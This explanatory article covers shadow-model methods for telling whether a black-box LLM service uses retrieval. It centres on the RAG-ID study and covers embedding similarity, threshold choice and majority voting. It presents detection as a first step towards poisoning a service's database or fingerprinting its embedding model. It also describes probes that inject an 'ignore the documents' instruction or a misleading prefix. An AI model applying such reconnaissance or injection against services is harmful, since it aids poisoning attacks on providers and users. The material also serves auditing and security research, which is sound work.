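# Shadow-Model Attacks on Black-Box LLM Services: Detecting Retrieval with a Stand-In Model

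## LLM services, retrieval and the origin of shadow models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Most people use one through a service, either by typing a question into a chat window or through a program that sends the question to an interface (an API). Some services also return token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each word or piece of a word. Providers often disclose little else. The model may have answered from what it learned in training, or the service may first have searched a collection of documents and given the model a few passages. The text the user receives may not show whether the service searched for anything.

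In *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question from outside the service. Their framework, RAG-ID, contains six methods. The most accurate one sends the same prompt to a second model that does no retrieval and measures how far the two answers differ. This second model is called the shadow model. The attacker can query it freely and uses it to approximate the target, which is the service under test and the model inside it. The comparison is only as reliable as this approximation, since two different models will often answer the same prompt differently even when neither uses a database.

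### How retrieval works

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and described it as combining two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information stored in the network's weights after training. Their system used BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. Non-parametric memory is a searchable database, in their case Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. Changing the weights requires further training, but anyone maintaining the database can edit it directly, and Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates the information the system uses.

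The work starts before any question arrives. An embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related matters get similar vectors. When a question *x* comes in, the system embeds it too and compares it with each passage *z*. Lewis and colleagues scored the match by the inner product of the two vectors, **d**(*z*)·**q**(*x*), and in training kept the five or ten passages with the highest scores. The system then joins these passages to the question and gives the whole to the model. A current service usually adds a system prompt, the provider's standing instructions. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) gives the final input as

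p′ = p_s ⊕ D_k ⊕ p,

which is the system prompt, the *k* retrieved documents and the user's question, end to end. From there the model generates text as it would from any other prompt.

Jiang and colleagues built their test services on this pattern, with five passages per question and an instruction to answer from the passages or reply "I don't know." One of their examples asks which of two writers, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers, came from England. The model cannot answer on its own, but it names Childers when its prompt includes a passage describing Roth as an American novelist. A model's plain answer is the one it gives without retrieval (called "LLM-Only" in the literature).

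An answer can draw on both the model's weights and the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so the weights must have supplied at least part of those answers. Retrieval also doesn't always make answers noticeably better. Jiang and colleagues measured its effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 11.36% to 31.56% for LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, but lowered it from 43.48% to 42.54% for GPT-4o. A user therefore couldn't tell from answer quality alone whether a service running GPT-4o used retrieval.

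*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a way to train retrieved knowledge into an additional parametric memory, which avoids the overhead of searching at every query. A service built this way would contain knowledge its base model lacks, but would fetch nothing when the user asks a question. For detection, retrieval means fetching at the time of the query.

### Who wants to know

An attacker wants to know whether a service uses retrieval because many attacks only make sense if it does. A model that answers from its weights has no database to tamper with. PoisonedRAG plants false passages in the database for the model to repeat, and *DiscourseFlip* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the opinions in a retrieval service's answers. Jiang and colleagues point out that most published attacks assume the attacker knows details that providers keep to themselves, starting with whether the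 service retrieves at all. After detecting retrieval, an attacker can try to learn more about the system. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) identified which embedding model a service searches with in 92.5% of attempts, using only the generated answers. They compare such work to fingerprinting a computer's operating system to pick an exploit for it.

Customers have a more innocent reason to test for retrieval, because a hospital or law firm may be paying for a service that is advertised as consulting a specialist library. Building the library is expensive because the provider has to collect the documents, split them up, embed them and store the result. A dishonest provider therefore has some reason to advertise retrieval and skip it. A provider can also own a database and never search it, so proof that the database exists doesn't show that the service uses it.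 Jiang and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 crackdown on deceptive AI claims, as well as evidence that some APIs may not run the advertised model.

Competitors would also like to know how a rival's product gets its answers. Jiang and colleagues list this among the uses of their framework and concede that irresponsible use could damage the provider's intellectual property.

### Shadow models before language models

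Shadow models come from research on membership inference, the problem of determining whether a given record was in a model's training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied whether someone who can only query a model can do this. Their targets were classifiers, which take a record and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone in the training set has the disease. Later work applies membership inference to documents in a retrieval database.

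A model often behaves differently on records it trained on, mostly because it has overfitted to them. The attacker can't study this difference directly in the target without knowing which records it trained on. In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker therefore trains several shadow models to imitate the target. The attacker chooses the training dataset for each shadow model, and so knows which records it contains. The attacker then queries the shadow models with records from inside and outside their training data, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two apart. Finally, the attacker applies the attack model to the target's outputs to predict which records the target trained on.

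Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. Some of their targets were classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms had trained on 10,000 shopping records with default settings. Median precision, the share of records flagged as members that really were members, was 0.94 for Google and 0.74 for Amazon. Neither company revealed what type of model it had built, so the attackers paid the same platform to train the shadow models, reasoning that similar models trained on similar data by the same service behave similarly. Later work kept the idea that the shadow should resemble the target, but still had to work out how closely.

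In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took up that question by removing one assumption after another. The number of shadows made little difference. Against a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, precision was 0.95 with either one shadow or ten, and recall (the share of members found) was 0.95 with one and 0.94 with ten. Halving or doubling the shadow's main settings, such as the number of hidden units, lowered performance by only a few points.

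The type of model mattered more. When the shadow used a different classification algorithm from the target, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) against a neural network, Salem and colleagues found the results "not very promising". They therefore trained one shadow of each common type and pooled the outputs. The pool did as well as a single shadow of the right type against a neural network (precision of 0.88 versus 0.86), but worse against a random forest (0.94 versus 1.0). This approach assumes that the pool contains the right type, which is easy to arrange when only a handful of classifier types are in common use. Attackers who do not know a service's language model also use a pool of shadow models, called a surrogate pool, but they have far less reason to expect that it contains the right one.

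Salem and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the shadow's data resemble the target's. A shadow trained on newsgroup posts supported an attack on the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. This worked because the shadow only supplied examples of how a classifier's three highest probabilities look on records from its training set and on new ones, and no longer imitated the target. The pattern in those probabilities was much the same for these two datasets. A last version of the attack used no shadow, put a threshold on the target's highest probability, and performed only slightly worse.

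The classic technique is still used and still requires a lot of computation. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack with 256 shadow models and notes that attackers usually give shadow models the same architecture as the target. In its experiments, attacks were weaker when the shadow models' output distributions overlapped less with the target's. Computation is an even greater obstacle for models that process text and other sequences. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the standard evaluation as often impractical because it would require training too many models.

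A shadow LLM shares its name with the classic shadow model but little of its procedure. Jiang and colleagues credit Shokri and colleagues with the inspiration, but their shadow is an existing model that the attacker queries without training it. The attacker needs a classic shadow only until the attack model is built, and from then on queries only the target. A shadow LLM has to answer every question that the target answers, because its plain answer is the baseline for that question. The finding in *ML-Leaks* that a shadow trained on unrelated data often works therefore does not carry over. It applies when the shadow is used to train an attack model on a general pattern, whereas a shadow LLM has to stand in for one particular model.

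### White-box, black-box and the measures of success

Readers of the security literature will expect "white-box" to mean that the attacker can inspect the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (training settings). Shokri and colleagues used the term for models whose structure and parameters the attacker knows.

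In work on detecting retrieval, the term "white-box" implies much less access. Jiang and colleagues call a setting white-box when the attacker knows which model the service runs and which database it claims to use. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights. GPT-4o is one of their white-box targets, although they could reach it only through its official API. NIST would probably classify this as a gray-box attack, its label for the range between full knowledge and almost none.

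In the same usage, a setting is black-box when the attacker lacks knowledge of the target's model, its database, or both. Jiang and colleagues call these three cases LLM-agnostic, database-agnostic and fully agnostic. The identical-model assumption, that shadow and target are the same model, can be made whenever the attacker knows the target's model. It therefore covers the white-box and database-agnostic settings and fails in the other two.

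As for success, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of retrieval services it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of plain services it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Jiang and colleagues collect answers to the same questions with and without retrieval, so the two classes are equal in size and a coin toss scores 50%. On balanced data of this kind

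accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

An accuracy of 75% can thus mean a TPR of 75% with an FPR of 25%, or a TPR of 50% with an FPR of 0%.

Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A laxer threshold catches more retrieval services but raises more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues normally pick the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, which on balanced data is equivalent to maximising accuracy. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold, because the curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Salem and colleagues reported an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets for their attack without a shadow model.

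Averages of this sort can make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that attacks should be judged by their TPR at a very low FPR, 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier membership attacks did poorly by that standard. Jiang and colleagues also report TPR at a fixed FPR, but they set it at 20%.

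The difference matters when the detector is used outside the balanced test set. Suppose it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and an attacker runs it on 1,000 services, of which 100 use retrieval. It flags 90 of those, but also 90 of the 900 plain services, so half of the flagged services have no database to poison. For a customer checking a provider's claim to use retrieval, a missed detection is the worse mistake, because it makes an honest provider look dishonest.

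## How comparing answers with a shadow model reveals retrieval

Whether retrieval influenced an answer depends on what the service would have said to the same question without any documents. An outsider never sees both answers, and if the service answered without retrieving, nothing in the text shows this.

Jiang and colleagues use the shadow model's reply as an estimate of what the target would have said without retrieval. They treat a large difference between that reply and the target's actual answer as a sign that the target used retrieved documents. RAG-ID also includes a method that instructs the service to ignore its documents, which would get the no-retrieval answer from the target itself, but only if the service follows the instruction.

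Two answers can differ for reasons other than retrieved documents. Language models generate text partly at random, so the target might have answered differently on another try. The shadow may also be a different model, with different knowledge and tendencies. The test can't separate these causes and attributes any large difference to retrieval. When the shadow is the same model as the target and gets the same instructions, random variation is the only other cause. The method then assumes that this variation changes an answer less than retrieved documents do.

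### The embedding test

Jiang and colleagues call the method the sentence embedding-based attack. For a single question it has five steps.

1. The attacker sends the question to the service and records the answer, *R*.
2. The attacker sends the same question to the shadow and records its plain answer, *R′*.
3. An embedding model *E* converts each answer into a vector.
4. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the similarity score *s*.
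5. The attacker compares *s* with a threshold λ chosen beforehand.

The score is

s = ⟨E(R), E(R′)⟩ / (‖E(R)‖ × ‖E(R′)‖).

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only their directions matter. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Slightly negative scores also occur. The verdict is then

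retrieval if s ≤ λ, plain if s > λ.

For *E*, Jiang and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public model that turns a text into 384 numbers. A retrieval service has an embedding model of its own for searching the database, but the attacker doesn't need to know which one, because *E* only compares finished answers. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, the model averages over the whole text and scales the resulting vector to length 1. With vectors of length 1, the score is simply the inner product, and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance *d* between them follows from it:

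d² = 2 − 2s.

Jiang and colleagues measured both the distance and the score and observed that one tends to fall as the other rises. For vectors of equal length, the relation is exact, so a threshold on the distance would give the same results as the matching threshold on the score.

The model also cuts off text after the first 256 word pieces, so differences beyond that point don't affect the score. A single changed name will also usually move the average less in a long answer than in a short one. These limits hardly mattered in the experiments because the prompts asked for answers that were "short and concise". An attacker testing a service that tends to give long answers would benefit from asking for short ones too.

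The question of whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers came from England shows how a large gap arises. The shadow model has no passage on Roth, so it should answer "I don't know." If the service uses retrieval, it should name Childers, and the similarity score between the two answers should be low. If it doesn't, it should also answer "I don't know," and the score should be close to 1.

The gap would be smaller if the shadow had guessed wrong instead of declining to answer. "Henry Roth was from England" and "Robert Erskine Childers was from England" give conflicting answers, but they share a form and most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them fairly close together. The score measures how similar two texts are, not whether they agree. A short refusal and a short factual answer are about the easiest pair for the test to tell apart.

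### Do documents change answers more than chance does?

A language model draws each token of its answer from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model picks the likelier word 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues set all their models to 0.1, which keeps random variation low but does not remove it. They also gave the plain and retrieval services nearly the same prompt, omitting only the passages and the instruction to use them from the plain version, to minimize how much differences in the instructions added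 to the gap.

They then compared each service's answers with those of a shadow running the same model. The table gives the mean similarity scores on HotpotQA.

| Target model | Plain answers against shadow | Retrieval answers against shadow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.47 |
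| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The premise holds on average for all six models. The left column shows how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question twice, and LLaMA-3-8B was the least consistent. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the averages were 0.94 and 0.70 on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a question set whose database consists of web pages found through Bing.

The scores varied widely around these averages. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's plain scores were above 0.9. Many of its retrieval scores were lower, with a cluster between 0 and 0.2, roughly what one would expect from comparing a name with a refusal. Since the retrieval scores still averaged 0.70, a good number of retrieval answers must have been very close to the shadow's. The test conditions also favoured the premise. At a higher temperature, the plain answers would vary more, their scores would fall, and the two groups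 would overlap further.

Retrieved documents can change an answer even when they don't help. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured how often adding passages made small models fail questions they could answer without help. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, passages that contained the answer did about as much damage as irrelevant ones. Telling the model that it could ignore the passages made little difference. On 200 questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% correctly without retrieval, 12.0% when told to use the passages and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped. Although this harms users, it helps with detecting retrieval because a useless passage can still leave a trace in the answer. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

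The test detects changes in answers, regardless of whether the answers are correct. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes cases in which retrieval replaced one wrong answer with another. The embedding test may still detect such a change, even though the user gets no better answer. GPT-4o is a clearer example, since retrieval hardly changed its share of correct answers on HotpotQA but lowered its mean similarity score from 0.95 to 0.59.

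The test reveals little when the model already knows the answer. *TILES* (2026) measured how much retrieval helps recent models on business tasks, grouped by how much the model could already know. Retrieval raised accuracy by 64.3 points on tasks that depended on information the models could not have seen in training, by 18.1 points on tasks built on public information, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on control tasks where no information was missing. The models scored about 96% on the control tasks without any documents, so they must have got most of them right with or without retrieval. Correct answers to the same question tend to be similar, and a shadow model would probably have given much the same ones.

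A customer who wants to check that a legal service consults its library should therefore ask about documents that only the library is likely to hold, and avoid famous cases that any large model can reproduce. An attacker who knows nothing about the database will find it harder to choose such questions.

A service can search its database on every query but answer as if it hadn't, because the model ignores the results. The embedding test would then detect no retrieval. Whether that is a mistake depends on the test's purpose. An attacker who wants to poison the database has little to gain from a service that ignores it, but a provider accused of skipping the search could truthfully reply that it searches every time. *RePCS* (2025) presents a test for whether a retrieval system makes meaningful use of what it retrieves, with an AUC of 0.918 on its benchmark.

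### Setting the threshold

The threshold λ should separate the two groups of scores as well as possible, but the attacker can't set it from the target's own scores without knowing whether the target uses retrieval. When the attacker knows both the model and the database, Jiang and colleagues build two services themselves, one with retrieval and one without. They choose questions that suit the database and collect three answers to each: the shadow's plain answer, a plain answer from the target's model, and an answer from that same model with retrieval. Comparing each of the last two answers with the shadow's gives two scores per question, one labelled "plain" and the other "retrieval".

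This part of the method most closely resembles the classic shadow-model attack, but Shokri and colleagues used their labelled examples to train a classifier, while the embedding test requires only a single number.

To pick that number, Jiang and colleagues try different thresholds and keep the one with the highest value of Youden's index, or *J*, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

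J(λ) = TPR(λ) − FPR(λ).

*J* is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that flags retrieval services and plain services equally often. Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, places the best threshold where the ROC curve is highest above the diagonal, the line that guessing would produce.

An invented example with ten scores shows the procedure. Suppose five plain answers score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 against the shadow, and five retrieval answers score 0.92, 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. Four possible thresholds give these results:

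| Threshold λ | TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the test catches four of the five retrieval answers and raises no false alarms. It misses the one that scored 0.92, which retrieval left essentially unchanged. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would catch that answer but also flag three plain answers. No threshold classifies all ten answers correctly, because this retrieval answer is closer to the shadow model's answer than some of the plain answers are.

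Any threshold from 0.70 up to just below 0.86 gives the same *J* of 0.8, so these ten scores are not enough to choose between 0.71 and 0.85. The choice would matter for a new answer that scored 0.80. The 90% is also optimistic, because the threshold was chosen and tested on the same ten scores.

Medical researchers have measured how large this bias can be. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew many small samples from the records of 44,503 people and chose the cutoff with the highest *J* in each. The chosen cutoffs varied from sample to sample and made the questionnaire look more accurate than it was. In an earlier study they cite, of a postnatal depression questionnaire, samples of 100 people produced best cutoffs from 5 to 17 and overstated sensitivity (the true positive rate) by 7 percentage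 points on average. With samples of 1,000 people, the cutoffs ranged from 8 to 13 and the average overstatement fell to 1 point.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on 80% of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. HotpotQA has 7,405 questions, so almost 6,000 are used to choose the threshold. An attacker who calibrates on a few dozen questions should expect a less reliable threshold.

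Maximising *J* also involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Youden wrote that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this is true only when half of the cases are positive. If a share *P* of all services use retrieval, then *J* counts one missed retrieval service as heavily as

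(1 − P) / P

wrongly flagged plain services. With equal classes, as in the experiments, the ratio is 1. If only one service in ten uses retrieval, it is 9, and the threshold with the highest *J* accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses. That may suit an attacker for whom a wasted attempt costs little.

*J* suits a customer much less. Suppose nine in ten providers who advertise retrieval really use it. The ratio is then 1/9, so *J* weights one cheating provider who escapes detection the same as nine honest providers whose retrieval goes undetected. A customer wants nearly the opposite. Smits advises deciding first how bad each mistake is, then choosing the threshold to match.

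A simpler alternative is to fix the false positive rate, which depends only on the plain scores. An attacker who accepts a rate of 20% can set the threshold so that a fifth of the plain scores fall at or below it. In the invented example, that threshold is 0.86. This method requires two plain answers per question and no copy of the database, but without retrieval answers, the attacker can't tell how many retrieval services the threshold will catch. When the target's model or database is unknown, Jiang and colleagues instead average thresholds from other models and databases.

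### Voting over several questions

One question is weak evidence, since the model may already know the answer or the database may not contain it. Jiang and colleagues therefore send *m* different questions (10 by default), run the test on each, and take the majority result. The questions have to differ because, at a temperature of 0.1, repeating a question would mostly produce the same answer. Ties are possible when *m* is even, and the paper gives no rule for breaking them. If the test correctly identifies a service that uses retrieval on 70% of questions, ten votes will split five to five about 10% of the time.

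Eleven questions avoid the problem. If the test flags a service on each question with probability *p*, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least six of the eleven votes say "retrieval" is

P(majority) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of eleven. The formula works for both error rates. For a retrieval service *p* is the true positive rate, and for a plain service it is the false positive rate.

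| Chance of a flag on one question | Chance of a flag after 11 votes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

Voting pushes every probability away from one half. A detection rate of 70% per question rises to 92%, but a rate of 40% falls to 25%, so voting amplifies the effect of a bad threshold as well as a good one. The marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and has the opposite effect if each is more likely to be wrong.

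This complicates calibration, because the threshold with the highest *J* on single questions is not always the best one for a vote. In the invented example, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.87 are equally good on a single question, with a *J* of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. After eleven independent votes, the stricter threshold, 0.50, has a balanced accuracy of about 88%, because its true positive rate rises only from 60% to 75%. The 0.87 threshold reaches about 99%, because its true positive rate rises from 80% to 99% and its false positive rate falls from 20% to 1%.

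A simple majority isn't always the right rule either. A strict threshold might flag 40% of questions when the service uses retrieval and 5% when it doesn't. Each flag is then useful evidence, since it is eight times as likely to come from a retrieval service as from a plain one, but a majority vote over eleven questions detects only 25% of retrieval services. Reporting retrieval whenever at least three of the eleven questions are flagged raises the detection rate to 88%, with a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that a simple majority is optimal when all voters are equally competent and the two options are symmetric. Detecting retrieval is often asymmetric, because a question the model can already answer without retrieval produces a miss even when the test is working properly.

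This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, but eleven questions to one service share the same database, shadow model and threshold. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that any common cause can make votes depend on one another, even among jurors who never speak to each other. If the database covers medicine and the questions are about novelists, most of the questions will fail together.

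Suppose the database covers the subject of the questions in half of all retrieval services, and the test catches retrieval on 90% of questions in that half and 40% in the other. A single question then detects 65% of the services on average. A majority vote over eleven questions detects nearly all the services in the first half but only 25% in the second, or 62% overall, which is slightly worse than a single question. Adding more questions would lower the overall rate towards 50%. If each question instead had an independent 65% chance of catching retrieval, the eleven-question vote would detect 85% of the services.

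*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found a similar effect in systems that vote among a language model's repeated answers. More calls improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones, so overall performance on a mix of both could rise and then fall. Jiang and colleagues saw little gain beyond ten questions. An attacker with a larger budget would probably do better to spread the questions over more subjects, so that one gap in the database cannot determine most of the votes.

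## Accuracy when the shadow is the same model as the target

Jiang and colleagues tested the white-box case, in which the shadow runs the same model as the target, on six models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. The other four were open models that the researchers ran on their own hardware: Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B, and Mistral-7B.

For each model they built a plain service and a retrieval service for each of three question sets.

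| Question set | Questions | Passages in the database | Source of the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 5.2 million | Wikipedia |
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 2.7 million | Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | 6,980 | 8.8 million | Web pages found through Bing |

The retriever, Contriever, retrieved the five passages for each question. The attacker's questions always came from the database's own question set, so they were at least on subjects the database covered.

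With votes over ten questions, the embedding test was more than 90% accurate for all 18 combinations of model and question set, and close to 100% for many of them.

Jiang and colleagues also reported how much retrieval the test detected at a false positive rate of 20%. For the four open models, it detected 100% on every question set. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it detected 83.9% on HotpotQA, 99.0% on Natural Questions and 99.8% on MS MARCO. For GPT-4o, it detected 99.3% on Natural Questions and 100% on MS MARCO, but only 29.3% on HotpotQA.

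### The weak result for GPT-4o

The 29.3% is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 93.75% to 95.75% for the same model and questions. On balanced data, an accuracy of 93.75% requires a true positive rate of at least 87.5% and a false positive rate of at most 12.5%. Loosening the threshold until the false positive rate reached 20% could not lower the true positive rate.

The most likely explanation is that the 20% refers to single questions and the 29.3% to votes over ten. Several other methods in RAG-ID catch exactly 0% at this setting, which would be strange for single questions but is easy to get from a vote, since voting pushes low rates towards zero. On this reading, the test flagged about 37% of GPT-4o's individual retrieval answers if a five-to-five tie counts as retrieval, or 46% if it doesn't. The vote would also have cut the false positive rate from 20% to about 3% or less. A looser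 threshold that flags well over half of the retrieval answers and well under half of the plain ones can still give an accuracy above 90% after ten votes.

An attacker who can ask only one question, or who wants few false alarms, should therefore not expect 90% accuracy against a service like this one.

The average similarity scores don't explain why GPT-4o was harder than the others. Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's average on HotpotQA by 0.36 and Mistral-7B's by only 0.26, yet the test caught all of Mistral-7B's retrieval. The difference lies in how the scores spread around the average. Jiang and colleagues also give the average distance between retrieval answers and the shadow's answers, 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Mistral-7B. Because *d*² = 2 − 2*s* for vectors of length 1, the two averages together determine the variance of the distance:

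Var(d) = (2 − 2 × mean of s) − (mean of d)².

The standard deviation is 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Mistral-7B. On a scale from 0 to about 1.4, a spread of 0.56 suggests that GPT-4o's answers fell largely into two groups, one nearly identical to the shadow's and one very different. No threshold can detect the first group without also flagging many plain answers. Mistral-7B's answers more often changed moderately, which is enough for detection when plain answers hardly change.

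### Other signals of retrieval

The other five methods in RAG-ID need no shadow model, and none was as accurate.

| Method | What the attacker examines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow comparison | Similarity to the shadow's plain answer | Above 90% |
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right | At most 67.39% |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities returned by the service | Above 60%, and above 70% in 10 of 18 cases |
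| Perplexity | How predictable the answer's wording is | 50% to 92% |
| Prompt injection | Change after an instruction to ignore the documents | 50% to 91% |
| Breaking the retriever | Change after adding a misleading phrase | 50% to 89% |

The correctness method reports retrieval whenever a response contains the correct answer. It misses most retrieval on HotpotQA because no model answered half of those questions correctly with documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 42.31% correctly with retrieval and 25.08% without, so the method's accuracy on a single question is 58.6%. GPT-4o's score fell slightly with retrieval, so the same calculation gives 49.5%, just below chance.

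For the method based on token probabilities, Jiang and colleagues took the 20 highest probabilities at each position in the answer, averaged them over the answer, and trained a small neural network on the averages to tell the two kinds of service apart. They needed a trained classifier because retrieval did not consistently raise or lower the probabilities. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it raised the average probability on Natural Questions and MS MARCO but lowered it on HotpotQA.

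Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. An answer drawn from a model's training should have lower perplexity under a second model than one drawn from retrieved passages. With perplexity measured by GPT-2, an early open model, accuracy was 92.07% for LLaMA-2-7B on HotpotQA, but 50% for GPT-4o on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

The last two methods send the target the same question twice, once altered, and compare the answers. One alteration is an instruction to ignore any documents and answer from the model's own knowledge. Against Mistral-7B, this did no better than chance on any question set. The other adds "The CEO of Apple, Tim Cook, asks:" before the question, which is meant to misdirect the search without changing what the model understands. The phrase often changed the plain service's answers too. On MS MARCO, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers with and without it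 had an average similarity of only 0.11 in the plain service and 0.05 in the retrieval service, and the method's accuracy was 50.07%.

A majority vote among the perplexity, injection and retriever-breaking methods beat the best of the three in only 6 of 18 cases. The vote's accuracy ranged from 55.94% to 97.67%.

### Changing the retrieval system

An attacker who knows the model and database may still not know which retriever the service uses or how many passages it retrieves. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the threshold they had chosen for Contriever with five passages on services with other settings. Using three other retrievers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for most models. GPT-3.5-Turbo varied the most, by 3.43 points on average between settings. Retrieving one, two or ten passages instead of five changed accuracy by an average of 5.42 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo,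 3.21 for GPT-4o and 2.50 for LLaMA-2-7B, and by less than one point for the rest.

They also tested two systems that search more than once, FLARE and IRCoT, using GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-8B on HotpotQA. FLARE searches while it writes, using its prediction of the next sentence as the query. IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning.

| System | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 93.75% | 98.78% |
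| IRCoT | 97.20% | 99.07% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points with FLARE and held steady or rose with IRCoT. Rewording the retrieved passages with two paraphrasing programs changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This small effect is expected because the shadow never receives the passages, and a paraphrase keeps the facts that make the target's answer differ from the shadow's.

All of these checks vary the target's retrieval but keep the shadow as the same model with the same plain prompt, so they don't show how well the test works with a poorer shadow.

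The number of questions mattered more for the weaker methods. On HotpotQA, asking ten questions instead of one raised the accuracy of prompt injection against LLaMA-2-7B by 19.41 points, the largest gain, while the embedding test gained less. For LLaMA-2-13B, extra questions made little difference to any method.

### How much of the gap comes from "I don't know"?

The prompts may account for some of the test's success. Jiang and colleagues took the retrieval prompt from earlier work on PoisonedRAG. It tells the model to say "I don't know" if it "cannot find the answer to the question". In the plain prompt, the condition is that it "cannot answer the question". This small change gives the two services different reasons to refuse. A plain service should refuse when the model can't answer from its training, while a retrieval service may also refuse when the model could answer but the passages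 don't contain the answer.

Suppose the model can name a novel's author without retrieval, but the search returns five passages about other books. The shadow names the author, while the retrieval service, instructed to answer only from the passages, replies "I don't know." The two answers get a very low similarity score, so the test correctly reports retrieval, even though the passages added no new information. The low score came from the easily recognised refusal, which the instruction caused when the search failed. A service that let its model answer without relying on the passages might have given the same answer as the shadow.

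Other experiments show that this kind of refusal is common. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, simple factual questions. It refused 2.7% of the questions when given no passages and 36.3% when given ten irrelevant ones. It refused 35.5% of the questions it could normally answer by itself. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it refused none.

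The tendency seems to come from instruction tuning. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models declining to answer when they receive a distracting or random document, even if they can answer from the question alone. The base version of Gemma3-27B, without that training, declined fewer than 5% of easy questions, whatever kind of document it received.

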